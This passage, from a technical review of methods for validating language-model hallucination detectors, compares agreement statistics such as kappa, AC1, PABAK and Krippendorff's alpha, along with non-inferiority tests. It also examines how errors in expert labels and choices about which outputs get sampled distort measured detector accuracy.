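The prevalence index, PI, is the share of outputs that both raters call hallucinated minus the share that both call sound. The bias index, BI, is the difference in how often they use the label "hallucinated". In the running example, PI is 0.08 − 0.765 = −0.685, and BI is 0.215 − 0.10 = 0.115, the over-flagging calculated earlier. If one label dominates, PI² is large, which raises chance agreement and lowers kappa. A nonzero BI has the opposite effect.

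For a detector, the effect of BI is often reasonable. A second detector could also make 155 mistakes on the 1,000 outputs but flag 101 outputs, almost the same number as the experts label hallucinated. With 78 false flags and 77 misses, it would find 23 of the 100 hallucinations, while the original detector finds 80. Its kappa would be 0.14, and few users would prefer it to the original.

The prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) sets the prevalence and bias indices to zero. Chance agreement is then always 0.5, and the formula reduces to 2Pₒ − 1, or 0.69 for the running example. PABAK is therefore raw agreement on a different scale, and the program that never flags anything gets 0.80.

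Kilem Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but a different chance term, 2q(1 − q), where q is the average of the two raters' rates of saying "hallucinated". In the running example, q is 0.1575, chance agreement is 0.265 and AC1 is 0.79. The chance term cannot exceed 0.5, and it shrinks as one label becomes rare. Scott's pi, an older coefficient related to kappa, also averages the two raters' rates, but its chance term is q² + (1 − q)², as given in *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*. The two chance terms add up to 1, so Scott's pi has a large chance term whenever AC1 has a small one.

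Supporters of AC1 argue that two careful raters should not score poorly just because a condition is rare. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* reports that four pairs of raters agreed on 88% to 100% of diagnoses of schizoid personality disorder, yet one pair's kappa was only 0.565. AC1 for the same ratings was 0.757. Gwet's explanation is that kappa's estimate of chance agreement can approach 1, when it should never exceed 0.5. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017) also argues for AC1, using three evaluators' ratings of 57 clinical trials.

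The argument is weaker when one of the raters is a detector meant to find the rare cases. The table compares the running example's detector with a program that never flags anything, at three prevalences.

| | Observed agreement | Kappa | PABAK | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector, 50% prevalence | 0.825 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Detector, 10% prevalence | 0.845 | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Detector, 2% prevalence | 0.849 | 0.14 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
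| Never flags, 2% prevalence | 0.980 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

At 2% prevalence, AC1 and PABAK both rank the program that never flags an output above the detector that finds 80% of hallucinations. The same problem appears in one of Shankar and Bangdiwala's tables, where two raters agree on 90 of 100 cases and each assigns the rare label to five cases, but never to the same ones. Kappa is −0.05, PABAK is 0.80 and AC1 is 0.89. Shankar and Bangdiwala consider it an advantage that AC1 stays close to the observed agreement. They recommend a similar measure, Bangdiwala's B, which is 0.895 for this table and would be 0.98 for the program that never flags an output. These values are defensible as measures of how often two raters conflict, but they are misleading for a hallucination detector because nearly all of the agreement is on sound outputs, where agreement is easy.

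Cicchetti and Feinstein proposed reporting agreement on each label separately. Positive agreement is twice the number of outputs that both raters call hallucinated, divided by the total number of "hallucinated" labels the two raters gave. In the running example, positive agreement is 160/315, or 0.51, and negative agreement, calculated the same way for the other label, is 1,530/1,685, or 0.91. The program that never flags an output has a positive agreement of 0 at any prevalence.

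### Several raters, missing labels and severity grades

Cohen's kappa compares two raters, but validation studies often have more. Fleiss's kappa calculates the share of pairs of raters who agree on each output, averages it over the outputs, and estimates chance agreement from the pooled labels. Suppose three physicians label ten outputs. They all call one hallucinated and seven sound, and they split two to one on the other two. On each split output, one of the three pairs agrees, so the average agreement is (8 + 2/3)/10 = 0.867. Six of the 30 labels are "hallucinated", so chance agreement is 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68 and Fleiss's kappa is 0.58.

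Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected if someone shuffled all the labels among the outputs. For the ten outputs, alpha is 0.60. This is slightly higher than Fleiss's kappa because alpha includes a correction for small samples, which hardly changes the result when the sample is large. In the running example, alpha between the flags and the expert labels is 0.42.

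Alpha is more flexible than Fleiss's kappa, which in its standard form requires the same number of labels for every output. If one physician skips some outputs, alpha uses the remaining pairs of labels and drops only the outputs with a single label. It can also weight disagreements by their size, so if experts grade errors as "none", "minor" or "dangerous", a disagreement between "none" and "dangerous" can count for more than one between neighbouring grades.

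The paradox affects both statistics. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* warns that it affects all kappa-like measures, and recommends checking each category's contribution separately. If the detector is added to the pool of raters, good agreement among the experts can also hide a poor detector. With three experts and one detector, for example, half of the six pairs of raters contain only experts.

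### Symmetry, thresholds and verbal scales

Kappa stays the same if the detector and the expert swap places, because the formula treats neither as the reference. Shankar and Bangdiwala distinguish validity, which is agreement with a gold standard, from reliability, which is agreement between raters when there is no gold standard. Validating a detector against experts is a question of validity, but kappa does not show which of the two was wrong. On the running example's 1,000 outputs, a detector with 37 true flags, 20 false flags and 63 misses also has a kappa of 0.43. It misses three times as many hallucinations as the original detector but raises about a seventh as many false alarms. The better choice might be different for a hospital than for a search engine, and kappa would not help with either decision because it is the same for both detectors.

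Kappa also depends on the threshold. In the seven-output example from the previous section, kappa is 0.36 if the detector flags only the highest-scoring output, 0.72 if it flags the top four and 0 if it flags all seven. The AUROC is 0.92 in all three cases. A kappa therefore describes a detector together with its threshold. For an LLM judge that answers only yes or no, the wording of the prompt acts as the threshold, since a stricter instruction produces more flags.

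Many studies describe kappa in words, usually on the scale of Landis and Koch, who called values up to 0.20 "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial" and higher values "almost perfect". They acknowledged that these divisions were arbitrary, and authors do not apply them consistently. For example, Abdaljalil, Kurban and Serpedin (2025), in *HalluVerse25*, call a kappa of 0.805 "perfect". On the Landis and Koch scale, the detector in the running example has "slight" agreement with experts at 2% prevalence, "moderate" at 10% and "substantial" at 50%. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* also applies the scale to AC1, which changes one pair's agreement from "moderate" to "substantial". *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* calls this use of the scale inappropriate because kappa and AC1 values are not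 comparable.

### Comparing the detector with another expert

Agreement among the experts is a better benchmark for a detector's kappa than a verbal scale. If two physicians have a kappa of 0.60 with each other, a detector with a kappa of 0.55 against them may be nearly as good as a third physician. If the physicians' kappa is 0.90, the same detector is clearly worse.

The detector and the experts must be compared against the same kind of reference. Suppose three experts and a detector each mislabel 10% of outputs, independently of one another. Two experts then agree on 82% of outputs, but the detector agrees with the majority vote of the three on 88%, because the vote cancels out some individual errors. The detector would seem better than the experts, although it is equally accurate. Comparing each expert with the majority vote would create the opposite bias, because each expert's own label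 is part of the vote, which raises their agreement with it to 91%. Researchers can avoid both biases by setting aside one expert's labels, comparing that expert and the detector with the remaining experts, and repeating this for each expert.

Similar agreement figures are not enough to show that a detector is as good as an expert. *ClinHallu* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared an LLM judge, Qwen3.5-27B, with two evaluators who had medical backgrounds. The evaluators agreed with each other on the correctness of 96.2% of a model's answers, with a kappa of 0.92. The judge agreed with them on 94.0% on average, with a kappa of 0.87. Disagreement was therefore more than 50% higher with the judge (6.0%) than between the evaluators (3.8%), though Yang and colleagues describe the results as a close match. They set no limit for an acceptable gap and give no confidence intervals.

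A non-inferiority test requires such a limit. The researchers choose a margin, the largest loss they would accept, preferably before they see the results. To show non-inferiority, they must reject the null hypothesis that the detector is worse than an expert by more than the margin. Suppose the margin is 0.10 on the kappa scale and the detector's kappa is 0.04 lower than the experts'. If the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.09 to 0.01, the detector is non-inferior. A smaller study might give an interval from −0.14 to 0.06. An ordinary test would find no significant difference, but the detector could still be worse by more than the margin, so the study has not shown non-inferiority.

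### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, combine a non-inferiority test with leaving out one annotator at a time. Their method needs at least two annotators, and they recommend three or more. For each output, it compares the share of the remaining annotators who chose the excluded annotator's label with the share who chose the language model's label. The model's advantage probability is the share of outputs on which its label matches at least as many of the remaining annotators as the excluded annotator's label does. The excluded annotator's advantage probability is defined in the same way, so a tie counts for both.

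Suppose three physicians and a detector label 100 outputs. Against the first physician, the detector ties on 80 outputs, does better on 8 and does worse on 12. Ties count for both, so the detector's advantage probability is 0.88 and the physician's is 0.92. A paired t-test checks whether the gap of 0.04 is significantly smaller than a margin, ε. Calderon and colleagues suggest a margin of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for other skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. The standard error here is 0.045, so the gap is 3.6 standard errors below the expert margin and the detector wins. With a margin of 0.1, the gap would be only 1.3 standard errors below, and the detector would not win. The test repeats this comparison for every physician, corrects for the number of comparisons, and passes the detector if it wins against at least half of them.

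The margin is largest for experts because their labels cost the most, so replacing them saves the most money. A margin of 0.2 seems generous in medicine or law, where mistakes are expensive too. Calderon and colleagues allow other margins if researchers justify them, and list the cost of annotation mistakes as one possible reason.

A more serious problem is that a program that never flags anything can pass when hallucinations are rare. Suppose the three physicians agree on all 100 outputs and label ten as hallucinated. The program ties with each physician on 90 outputs and loses on ten. The gap is 0.10, about 3.3 standard errors below the margin of 0.2, so the program wins all three comparisons. Calderon and colleagues found a similar weakness in SummEval, a set of summaries that experts rated from 1 to 5. There, 89% of the majority ratings for consistency with the source were 5, and a model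 that always answered 5 would pass.

Their solution is to weight each output by the inverse frequency of its majority label, so that hallucinated and sound outputs count equally overall. In the example, the gap becomes 0.5 and the program fails. Weighting makes the estimate less precise, because the 100 outputs carry only as much information as 36 equally weighted ones. Calderon and colleagues say that 50 to 100 items are usually enough. But at 2% prevalence, 100 outputs would contain about two hallucinations, so a validation study would need far more outputs or a sample with extra hallucinations.

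If only one expert is available, the test can compare how well the detector and non-experts match that expert's labels. This may show that the detector is preferable to cheaper annotators, but not that it is as good as a second expert. Weak non-experts would also make the detector look better than it is.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to studies in which different annotators label different items. The program repeatedly draws a random sample of items with three human labels each, replaces one label per item with the model's, and calculates Krippendorff's alpha before and after. The model passes if, in at least 95% of the samples, alpha falls by no more than 10% of the human disagreement (1 − α). If the experts' alpha is 0.60, for example, it can fall by at most 0.04. A detector that never flags anything would not pass easily, since if three experts agreed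 perfectly and 10% of items contained hallucinations, it would lower alpha from 1 to 0.46.

In simulations with 200 items, the test accepted 98% of models that were more accurate than the human annotators and fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate. The test needs more items when there are only two labels, such as hallucinated and sound. Omar and colleagues advise against using it if human agreement is below 0.2, because a model that labels at random started to pass when human agreement fell below 0.1. In their experiments on 20 datasets with 18 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, 71 of 201 combinations passed under the default prompt. Whether a model passed depended mainly on the dataset, so a pass on one task is weak evidence about others, and most of the tasks, such as rating restaurant reviews, had little to do with hallucination. Neither test can detect errors that the model shares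 with all the experts.

### Which statistic answers which question

| Question | Statistic |
|---|---|
| Do hallucinated outputs score higher than sound ones, whatever the threshold? | AUROC |
| How many hallucinations does the detector miss, and how many of its flags are wrong? | Sensitivity and precision at the chosen threshold, with the prevalence |
| Do the flags match the expert labels better than unrelated flags would in this sample? | Cohen's kappa, with the prevalence and the share flagged |
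| Do the detector and the expert agree on hallucinated outputs, or only on sound ones? | Positive and negative agreement |
| How often do two raters conflict, whichever label is involved? | Observed agreement; PABAK and AC1 are close relatives |
| How consistent are several experts, possibly with missing labels or severity grades? | Krippendorff's alpha |
| Does the detector match the experts about as well as another expert would? | A non-inferiority test, such as the alternative annotator test with weighting for rare labels |

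## How far expert labels can be trusted

AUROC and kappa compare a detector's output with labels, so a wrong label counts against a detector that was right. Studies of annotation show that expert labels are often wrong or disputed, and that many papers omit the information readers need to judge the labels.

### What studies disclose about their labels

*Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* (Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues, 2025) surveys 64 human evaluations of hallucination published between 2019 and 2024 in the main venues for language-processing research. Eighteen gave no annotation guidelines, 19 did not say what expertise the annotators had, and five did not define hallucination. Twenty-seven did not report agreement between annotators, although a chart in the survey shows 20 without an agreement statistic. Only eight supplied all ten details the survey looked for.

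Of the 37 evaluations that reported agreement, the survey rated agreement as high in 20, medium in 15 and low in two. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that researchers tend to leave out poor agreement scores, perhaps because reviewers treat them as a reason to reject a paper. If so, published agreement figures are too optimistic. Only 16 of the evaluations required domain expertise, so much of the field's human evaluation is not expert evaluation.

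Reporting in medicine is no better. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* (Khoruzhaya, Varyukhina and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 216 publications on summarising medical text with language models and found that 211 referred to no reporting standard.

### Errors that a first reading misses

Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, compared several ways of labelling the same text. They collected 541 answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infections from three 2025 chatbot models (Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-4.1) and split them into sections at line breaks. A section counted as erroneous if it contained a false claim or misstated certainty, risk or urgency.

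Twenty first-pass annotators, a mix of medical professionals, students in medical training and AI researchers, labelled the sections. GPT-5, acting as an LLM judge, then searched the same sections for errors. After both passes, 834 sections went to adjudication, in which a further reviewer settles a doubtful case. Nearly all of them needed it because the annotators disagreed with each other (402 sections) or because only GPT-5 had reported an error (389). General practitioners and fact-checkers each adjudicated every section. The general practitioners relied on their own knowledge, while the fact-checkers, online workers who had passed a fact-checking test, had to find published evidence.

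A first-pass annotator found only 21% of the errors by the practitioners' decisions and 20% by the fact-checkers'. The errors that the annotator flagged were more reliable, with 87% correct by the practitioners' decisions and 75% by the fact-checkers'. In the first pass, medical professionals found 12% of the errors, students 22%, and AI researchers 37%. The groups read different sections, and only the students and researchers had to look up a source, so this is not a fair test of medical knowledge. It does suggest that hiring clinicians is not enough to get complete labels.

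Part of the gap comes from the instructions. Under the guidelines, first-pass annotators did not need to check references, while the practitioners were told that citing a non-existent publication was a minor error. About a fifth of the sections the practitioners judged erroneous had a comment about citations. But the first pass also missed serious errors. In 35% of their initial judgements, the practitioners said the section contained false information that would hinder the patient's actions or understanding.

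Two annotators can still miss most errors. If each independently finds 21%, together they find 38%. An adjudicator who reviews only their disagreements never sees the errors both missed. A majority vote of three such annotators finds only 11%, fewer than a single annotator would. Finding 90% would take ten, with one positive label enough to mark an error, and real annotators would need more because they tend to overlook the same things.

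When expert labels miss errors, a good detector can appear to have very low precision. All first-pass annotators agreed on 1,339 sections and marked only six of them as erroneous. GPT-5 flagged five of those six, but its precision against these labels was 2%. The same output had 90% precision against the adjudicated labels.

The adjudicators often disagreed too. Practitioners and fact-checkers gave the same verdict in 73% of comparisons. In 18%, only the practitioner saw an error, and in 9%, only the fact-checker did. The cross-replication reliability, an extension of kappa for comparing two groups of raters, was 0.18. As with kappa, the low value partly reflects the sample, in which nearly every section was suspect. Still, disagreement in more than a quarter of comparisons is high for labels meant to be final. Two practitioners judging the same section disagreed 19% of the time, and two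 fact-checkers disagreed 33% of the time.

Cecil and Freedman then applied their method to MedExpert, an existing set of expert-labelled answers about pregnancy and young adults' mental health. GPT-5 had flagged 65 sections in which the original experts marked no error, and the new adjudicators upheld 51 of these flags (78%). The original experts had marked errors in 59 sections that GPT-5 did not flag, and the adjudicators upheld only 32 of these (54%). Some of the newly found errors were outside what MedExpert set out to label, such as a wrong statement about the use of stirrups during amniocentesis. Others could cause harm, including a claim about how much bleeding is normal after the procedure.

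### Definitions, ambiguity and the unit of judgement

Careful experts can label the same claim differently because reliable sources disagree. Cecil and Freedman's guidelines give the example of a chatbot that tells a patient that the flu virus survives on surfaces for up to 48 hours. Some reliable medical sources give 24 hours and others give longer, so the label can depend on which source an expert consults. More training would not resolve this. The guidelines had a separate category for claims disputed within medicine, which is more informative than forcing a yes-or-no answer.

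An overall rating of an answer can also conflict with a close check of its parts. First-pass annotators rated each answer on a three-point scale, but adjudicators identified nearly all the errors in individual sections, so the comparison is mostly between different people's judgments. Among answers with one or two sections, all found to contain errors, the most common overall rating was "fully accurate". Across all answers with at least two annotators, the correlation between overall accuracy and the share of erroneous sections was only −0.39. The labels for testing a detector that scores whole answers would therefore differ considerably depending on whether they came from overall impressions or a section-by-section check.

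Even when annotators agree that a sentence is wrong, they may mark different spans. Suppose a model writes that a drug gained approval in "March 1987", and both the month and the year are wrong. One annotator marks "March 1987" and another marks only "1987". The exact-match score is 0. Character F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall over characters, is 0.57, because the shorter span lies entirely within the longer one but covers only four of its ten characters.

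Belikova and Rykov studied the English part of Mu-SHROOM, a set of model outputs in which several annotators marked hallucinated spans. In 22% of the pairs of annotations that differed, one annotator's spans lay inside the other's. They also scored each annotator against the rest, as if that annotator were a detector. The table shows the average scores against the characters that most of the other annotators marked, and against those that at least one of them marked.

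| Measure | Marked by most others | Marked by at least one other |
|---|---|---|
| Exact span F1 | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| Character F1 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| Span Coverage F1 | 0.41 | 0.75 |

Span Coverage F1, Belikova and Rykov's own measure, gives full credit to any predicted span that lies inside a reference span. It rises with the broader reference while the other two measures fall, so the choice of measure and reference can change which of two detectors appears better. A detector can also earn a perfect score by marking a single character in each hallucinated passage. Belikova and Rykov recommend reporting Span Coverage F1 with a measure of overlap.

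The human scores are a useful benchmark for detectors. A detector with a character F1 of 0.65 against the majority would locate errors about as well as one of these annotators, even though 0.65 sounds mediocre.

### When a checker and a person disagree

When an automatic checker and a human label conflict, the human label is not always right. Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Long-form factuality in large language models*, tested a checker called SAFE, which splits a text into single facts, runs Google searches and asks a language model whether the results support each fact. On about 16,000 facts, SAFE and crowd workers gave the same label 72% of the time. The researchers then relabelled a random 100 of the disagreements themselves, with full internet access. They agreed with SAFE 76 times, with the crowd workers 19 times and with neither five times.

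If those 100 facts are representative, the crowd labels were wrong on at least 23% of all the facts (81% of the 28% in dispute), and SAFE was wrong on at least 7%. Both figures are minimums because the researchers did not recheck facts on which the two agreed. The result is weak evidence about experts, since the raters were crowd workers without domain expertise. The researchers who settled the disputes had also built SAFE, so independent judges would have been more convincing.

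In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) later asked PhD-level researchers to check claims in AI-written reports that answered questions from their own fields, in which each had published as a first author. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers, and about four-fifths of these contained a planted error. The specialists classified 60.8% of the test claims correctly, whereas someone who rejected every one would have scored about 80%. The specialists must therefore have accepted many false claims, which fits the first-pass annotators' failure to spot errors in medical answers.

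SAFE did not do well on this material either. Running on GPT-4.1, it classified 55.9% of the benchmark's claims correctly and recognised only 41% of the claims the literature supported. Huang and colleagues explain that such checkers read short search snippets, while the evidence for a research claim is often spread across a whole paper. SAFE's success against crowd workers therefore does not carry over to specialist text.

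### Remedies, and how they can bias the labels

Huang and colleagues found that specialists were much better at auditing than at labelling from scratch. In three further rounds, they saw an AI agent's verdict and reasons wherever the verdict differed from the current label, and decided whether to change the label. Accuracy on the hidden claims rose from 60.8% to 80.4%, then 85.3% and 90.9%, as the agents became stronger. Some of the gain may come from looking at the same claims again.

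The breakdown of the hidden claims, whose totals match the first audit, shows how an agent's advice affects a specialist's labels. On 28% of the claims, the specialist was initially wrong and the agent was right, and the specialist corrected four-fifths of these labels. On 16%, the specialist was initially right and the agent was wrong, and the specialist switched to the wrong label about one time in six. On another 11%, both were wrong, and none of these labels improved. An audit that starts from disagreements cannot find errors that both make.

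In Cecil and Freedman's study, it was harder to tell whether the suggested errors had swayed the practitioners or helped them correct their judgements. The practitioners first judged each section without help and reported an error in 65% of these judgements. After they read comments from people or GPT-5 about possible errors, the share rose to 85%. Almost every practitioner who had wanted to do more research now reported an error, as did about a third of those who had first reported none.

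The form encouraged this. Practitioners who had not already reported an error had to say how they would judge the section "assuming the comments are correct". The form also described the comments as coming from earlier reviewers, although GPT-5 had written nearly half of them. Some of the 20-point rise surely came from real errors that the practitioners had overlooked. But a persuasive false comment would have had the same effect, a risk Cecil and Freedman acknowledge. They recorded judgements before and after the comments, so readers can at least see the size of the shift.

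Researchers can limit a detector's influence on expert labels by collecting the labels before anyone sees the detector's output. If they need the detector to find rare errors, they can mix the outputs it flags with unflagged ones, hide the scores and shuffle the order. An adjudicator can then compare the arguments for and against an error without knowing which came from the detector.

Khoruzhaya and colleagues' checklist includes several of these precautions: at least two independent experts for each review, a random order, a measure of agreement and a stated way of resolving disagreements. Under its blinding rule, experts should not know whether a person or a machine wrote the summary. In a detector study, they also should not see the detector's flags. The checklist is based on the consensus of 11 specialists rather than an experiment testing which precautions work best.

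Access to evidence helps with errors that an expert cannot recognise from memory. In 12% of their first judgements, the practitioners said they could not decide without research, and the fact-checkers said so in 35%. But checking evidence takes time. Huang and colleagues needed more than 400 expert-hours for a benchmark of 944 claims, or about 25 minutes per claim. The first round of labelling took about two-thirds of that time. The three audits together took only the remaining third because each covered just the disputed claims.

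### How label errors change the AUROC

Suppose a share *a* of the "hallucinated" labels and a share *b* of the "sound" labels are wrong. Suppose also that, within each true class, the errors are independent of the detector's score, so that, for example, experts are equally likely to mislabel hallucinated outputs with low and high scores. Let *A* be the AUROC the detector would have with perfect labels.

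AUROC compares an output labelled hallucinated with one labelled sound. Both labels are right with probability (1 − a)(1 − b), and the detector then orders the pair correctly with probability A. Both are wrong with probability ab, which reverses the pair and makes the probability 1 − A. In all other cases the two outputs belong to the same true class, so the detector has an even chance. Adding the three cases gives

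measured AUROC − 0.5 = (1 − a − b)(A − 0.5)

Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, prove an equivalent formula. With a and b both 0.1, a true AUROC of 0.90 is measured as 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.82, and a perfect detector scores only 0.90. Two detectors keep their order because the same factor applies to both, but the difference between their measured AUROCs is a fifth smaller, so a study needs more outputs to detect it.

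The shares a and b are not the rates at which experts make mistakes. If experts miss 10% of hallucinated outputs and wrongly mark 10% of sound ones, then a and b depend on prevalence. With prevalence π, and with r for the share of hallucinated outputs that experts miss and s for the share of sound outputs that they wrongly mark, Menon and colleagues' conversion is

a = s(1 − π) / [(1 − r)π + s(1 − π)]

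b = rπ / [rπ + (1 − s)(1 − π)]

The table applies this to experts with r = s = 0.1.

| Prevalence | a | b | True 0.90 reads | Perfect detector reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| 2% | 0.84 | 0.002 | 0.56 | 0.58 |

When hallucinations are rare, experts who mislabel even a small share of correct outputs as hallucinated produce more false "hallucinated" labels than true ones. With perfect labels, AUROC does not depend on prevalence, but with these experts' labels it falls almost to chance when prevalence is 2%. Having a second expert confirm every positive label is therefore especially valuable at low prevalence, and it takes little extra work because there are few positive labels.

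Solving the formula for A gives an estimate of the true value:

A = [measured AUROC − (a + b)/2] / (1 − a − b)

*Differentially Private AUC Computation in Vertical Federated Learning* (2022) applies this correction to labels that a program flips to protect privacy, so the flip rates are known. In expert annotation, the rates have to be estimated, for instance by relabelling a random sample more carefully. The result is sensitive to that estimate. A measured AUC of 0.82 becomes 0.86 if a and b are both 0.05, and 0.92 if both are 0.12. Dividing by 1 − a − b also widens the confidence interval, which would roughly double for the 10% prevalence case in the table.

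### When the detector and the labeller make the same mistakes

The formula no longer holds if the label errors depend on the score, and the measured AUROC can then be too high. For example, a detector might score 100 hallucinated and 900 sound outputs. It ranks 80 blatant hallucinations above every sound output but cannot tell the other 20, which are subtle, from sound outputs. Its true AUROC is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90. If experts label 20 random hallucinations as sound, the measured AUROC is 0.89. If they label the 20 subtle ones as sound instead, the detector's low scores for those outputs count as correct, and the measured AUROC is 1.00.

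The formula offers a rough test for this. If a detector's errors are independent of the labellers' errors, its measured score should not on average exceed 1 − (a + b)/2. If careful relabelling suggests that a and b are both 0.1 and a detector scores 0.95, its mistakes probably coincide with the labellers', unless the estimates of a and b are too high or the sample is small.

Shared mistakes are most likely when the labels come from a system similar to the detector, or from experts who have seen its output. Cecil and Freedman measured a related advantage for GPT-5, which had supplied candidates for adjudication. The run that supplied them had a precision of 90% and a recall of 71% against the practitioners' labels, while nine new runs with the same model and prompt had medians of 82% and 67%. Gemini 3.5 Flash, a 2026 model given the same prompt, had medians of 83% and 59%. The difference between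 the GPT-5 runs does not prove that GPT-5 misled the practitioners. Some of the loss in precision probably occurred because real errors found by a new run counted as false alarms if nobody had adjudicated them. Even so, contributing to the labels clearly gives a detector an advantage.

The same concern applies to Huang and colleagues' own checker, DeepFact-Eval. With GPT-4.1, it classified 83.4% of their benchmark's claims correctly, far ahead of SAFE, but versions of DeepFact-Eval supplied the verdicts and reasons in two of the three audits that produced the final labels. Huang and colleagues warn that repeated updates can tune a benchmark to the reasoning of the systems that challenge it, and they plan new expert audits to correct this.

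They also tested DeepFact-Eval on benchmarks that it had not helped to build. On one, Factcheck-Bench, it initially matched 82% of the labels. After annotators relabelled the disputed cases without knowing the source of each verdict, its estimated accuracy rose to 93%. Blinding makes this result more credible than the SAFE comparison, but rechecking only the disputes can never lower a checker's measured accuracy, because cases where the checker agrees with a wrong label still count as correct. Relabelling a random sample of the agreed cases would expose some of these errors. Planting known errors can expose others, since the correct answers do not then depend on anyone's judgement, although planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than those that models make on their own.

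## Which outputs the experts are asked to label

Even if every expert label is correct, a detector's measured accuracy depends on which outputs the experts read. A random sample of the outputs users receive is closest to everyday use, but if 2% of outputs contain hallucinations, experts read about 50 outputs for each one they find. To get more errors in the same number of hours, researchers enrich the sample with errors, insert errors into correct text, or pick outputs on which detectors disagree.

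### Random samples

In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) had two experts compare 1,161 reviews of papers submitted to NeurIPS 2024, a machine-learning conference, with the papers themselves. Without seeing any detector output, the experts found hallucinations, meaning claims that the paper contradicted or did not support, in 20 reviews (1.7%). People wrote these reviews, so the errors are not model output. Rates this low also occur in model output. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, Asgari and colleagues had clinicians annotate 12,999 sentences from clinical notes written by language models, and 1.47% were hallucinated.

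Lin and colleagues then ran several detectors on the 1,161 reviews. They had trained two of the detectors on injected errors in reviews from another conference, ICLR 2024.

| Detector | Hallucinations found (of 20) | False flags (of 1,141) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, prompted | 17 | 3 | 85% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prompted | 20 | 376 | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 19 | 337 | 5% |
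| Qwen3-32B, trained on injected errors | 20 | 252 | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 14 | 388 | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on injected errors | 16 | 264 | 6% |

Training helped both Qwen models find more hallucinations with fewer false flags. Lin and colleagues suggest using the trained Qwen3-32B as a first screen, because it cuts 1,161 reviews to 272 without losing any of the 20. But 20 out of 20 is weak evidence of perfect sensitivity, since the 95% interval runs from 83% to 100%. Opus 4.7 caught 17 out of 20, with an interval from 62% to 97%, so the sample is too small to show which model misses fewer. The gap in false flags, 252 for Qwen3-32B and 3 for Opus 4.7, is far too large to be due to chance. Some of these flags may have been right, though, if the two experts overlooked errors as Cecil and Freedman's first-pass annotators did.

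### Enriched samples

The simplest way to enrich a sample is to draw more flagged outputs from a real collection. The outputs stay the same, and researchers can later correct for the uneven draw by weighting. Another way is to make the model fail more often. Belikova and Rykov call the resulting benchmarks semi-natural and cite PsiloQA as an example, whose makers withheld the text the model needed to answer the questions. Weighting cannot correct for this, because a model without its source text may make different errors from one that has misread it.

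Either kind of enrichment raises precision and kappa, and can also bias a detector trained on the sample. In *SHAM-Bench* (2026), a detector trained on PsiloQA, where 96% of the training examples contain hallucinations, overestimated the hallucination rate on datasets where hallucination was rare. Another detector, trained on summaries with mostly low hallucination rates, underestimated it.

### Injected errors

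*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) gives the usual reasons for injecting errors: natural ones are infrequent, unpredictable and expensive to annotate. Whoever inserts an error also knows exactly where it is. To inject errors, Lin and colleagues had a language model rewrite a sentence from a real review according to an instruction, such as to change a number. A second check discarded rewrites that kept the original meaning. MedVAL, a medical study covered in a later section, also uses perturbed outputs.

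Results on injected errors can differ greatly from results on real ones. On NeurIPS reviews, about half of which had an injected error, the trained Qwen3-32B had a precision of 87% and a recall of 85%. On the real NeurIPS reviews, its precision was 7%. Most of this drop is because errors are rarer in the real reviews. The detector flagged about 13% of sound reviews in the injected set, and if it had flagged the same share of sound reviews in the real set, its precision there would still have been only about 12%.

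The rest of the drop comes from the false-flag rate, which rose to 22%. The sound reviews in the injected set were probably easier, because Lin and colleagues kept only reviews that matched the conference's summary of the reviewers' opinions. They also found that the detector sometimes flagged a reviewer for quoting an exaggerated claim from the paper.

A detector may also learn to recognise traces of the injection. Lin and colleagues tested for this with errors injected by two other language models, and the F1 score of the trained Qwen3-32B fell by at most two percentage points. The detector therefore probably did not rely on one model's style, although all three models followed the same instructions. For detectors that use a model's internal activations, *PARALLAX* (2026) proposes a comparison with a simple classifier that is given only the text. If the two get a similar AUROC, the activations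 have added nothing. The comparison is useful because the prompt in four of the paper's six datasets contains both a correct and a hallucinated answer, so a detector might succeed by comparing their wording.

Even without such shortcuts, a detector may score lower on real errors than on synthetic ones. *HalluGen* (2025), which studies image restoration rather than text, reports that a detector trained on synthetic errors had AUROCs of 0.91 and 0.77 on two kinds of synthetic error and 0.73 on real outputs.

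### Outputs on which detectors disagree

Bao, Li and colleagues (*FaithBench*, 2025) wanted annotators to spend their time on difficult cases. They took summaries by ten models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from a public leaderboard. Five detectors judged the summaries: True-NLI, TrueTeacher, HHEM-2.1-Open, and GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo as LLM judges. A summary was "challenging" if the detectors disagreed about it. Bao and colleagues ranked the source passages by how many of their ten summaries were challenging, and kept the top 115, each of which had at least seven challenging summaries. They then removed unsuitable passages, which left 75 passages and 750 summaries.

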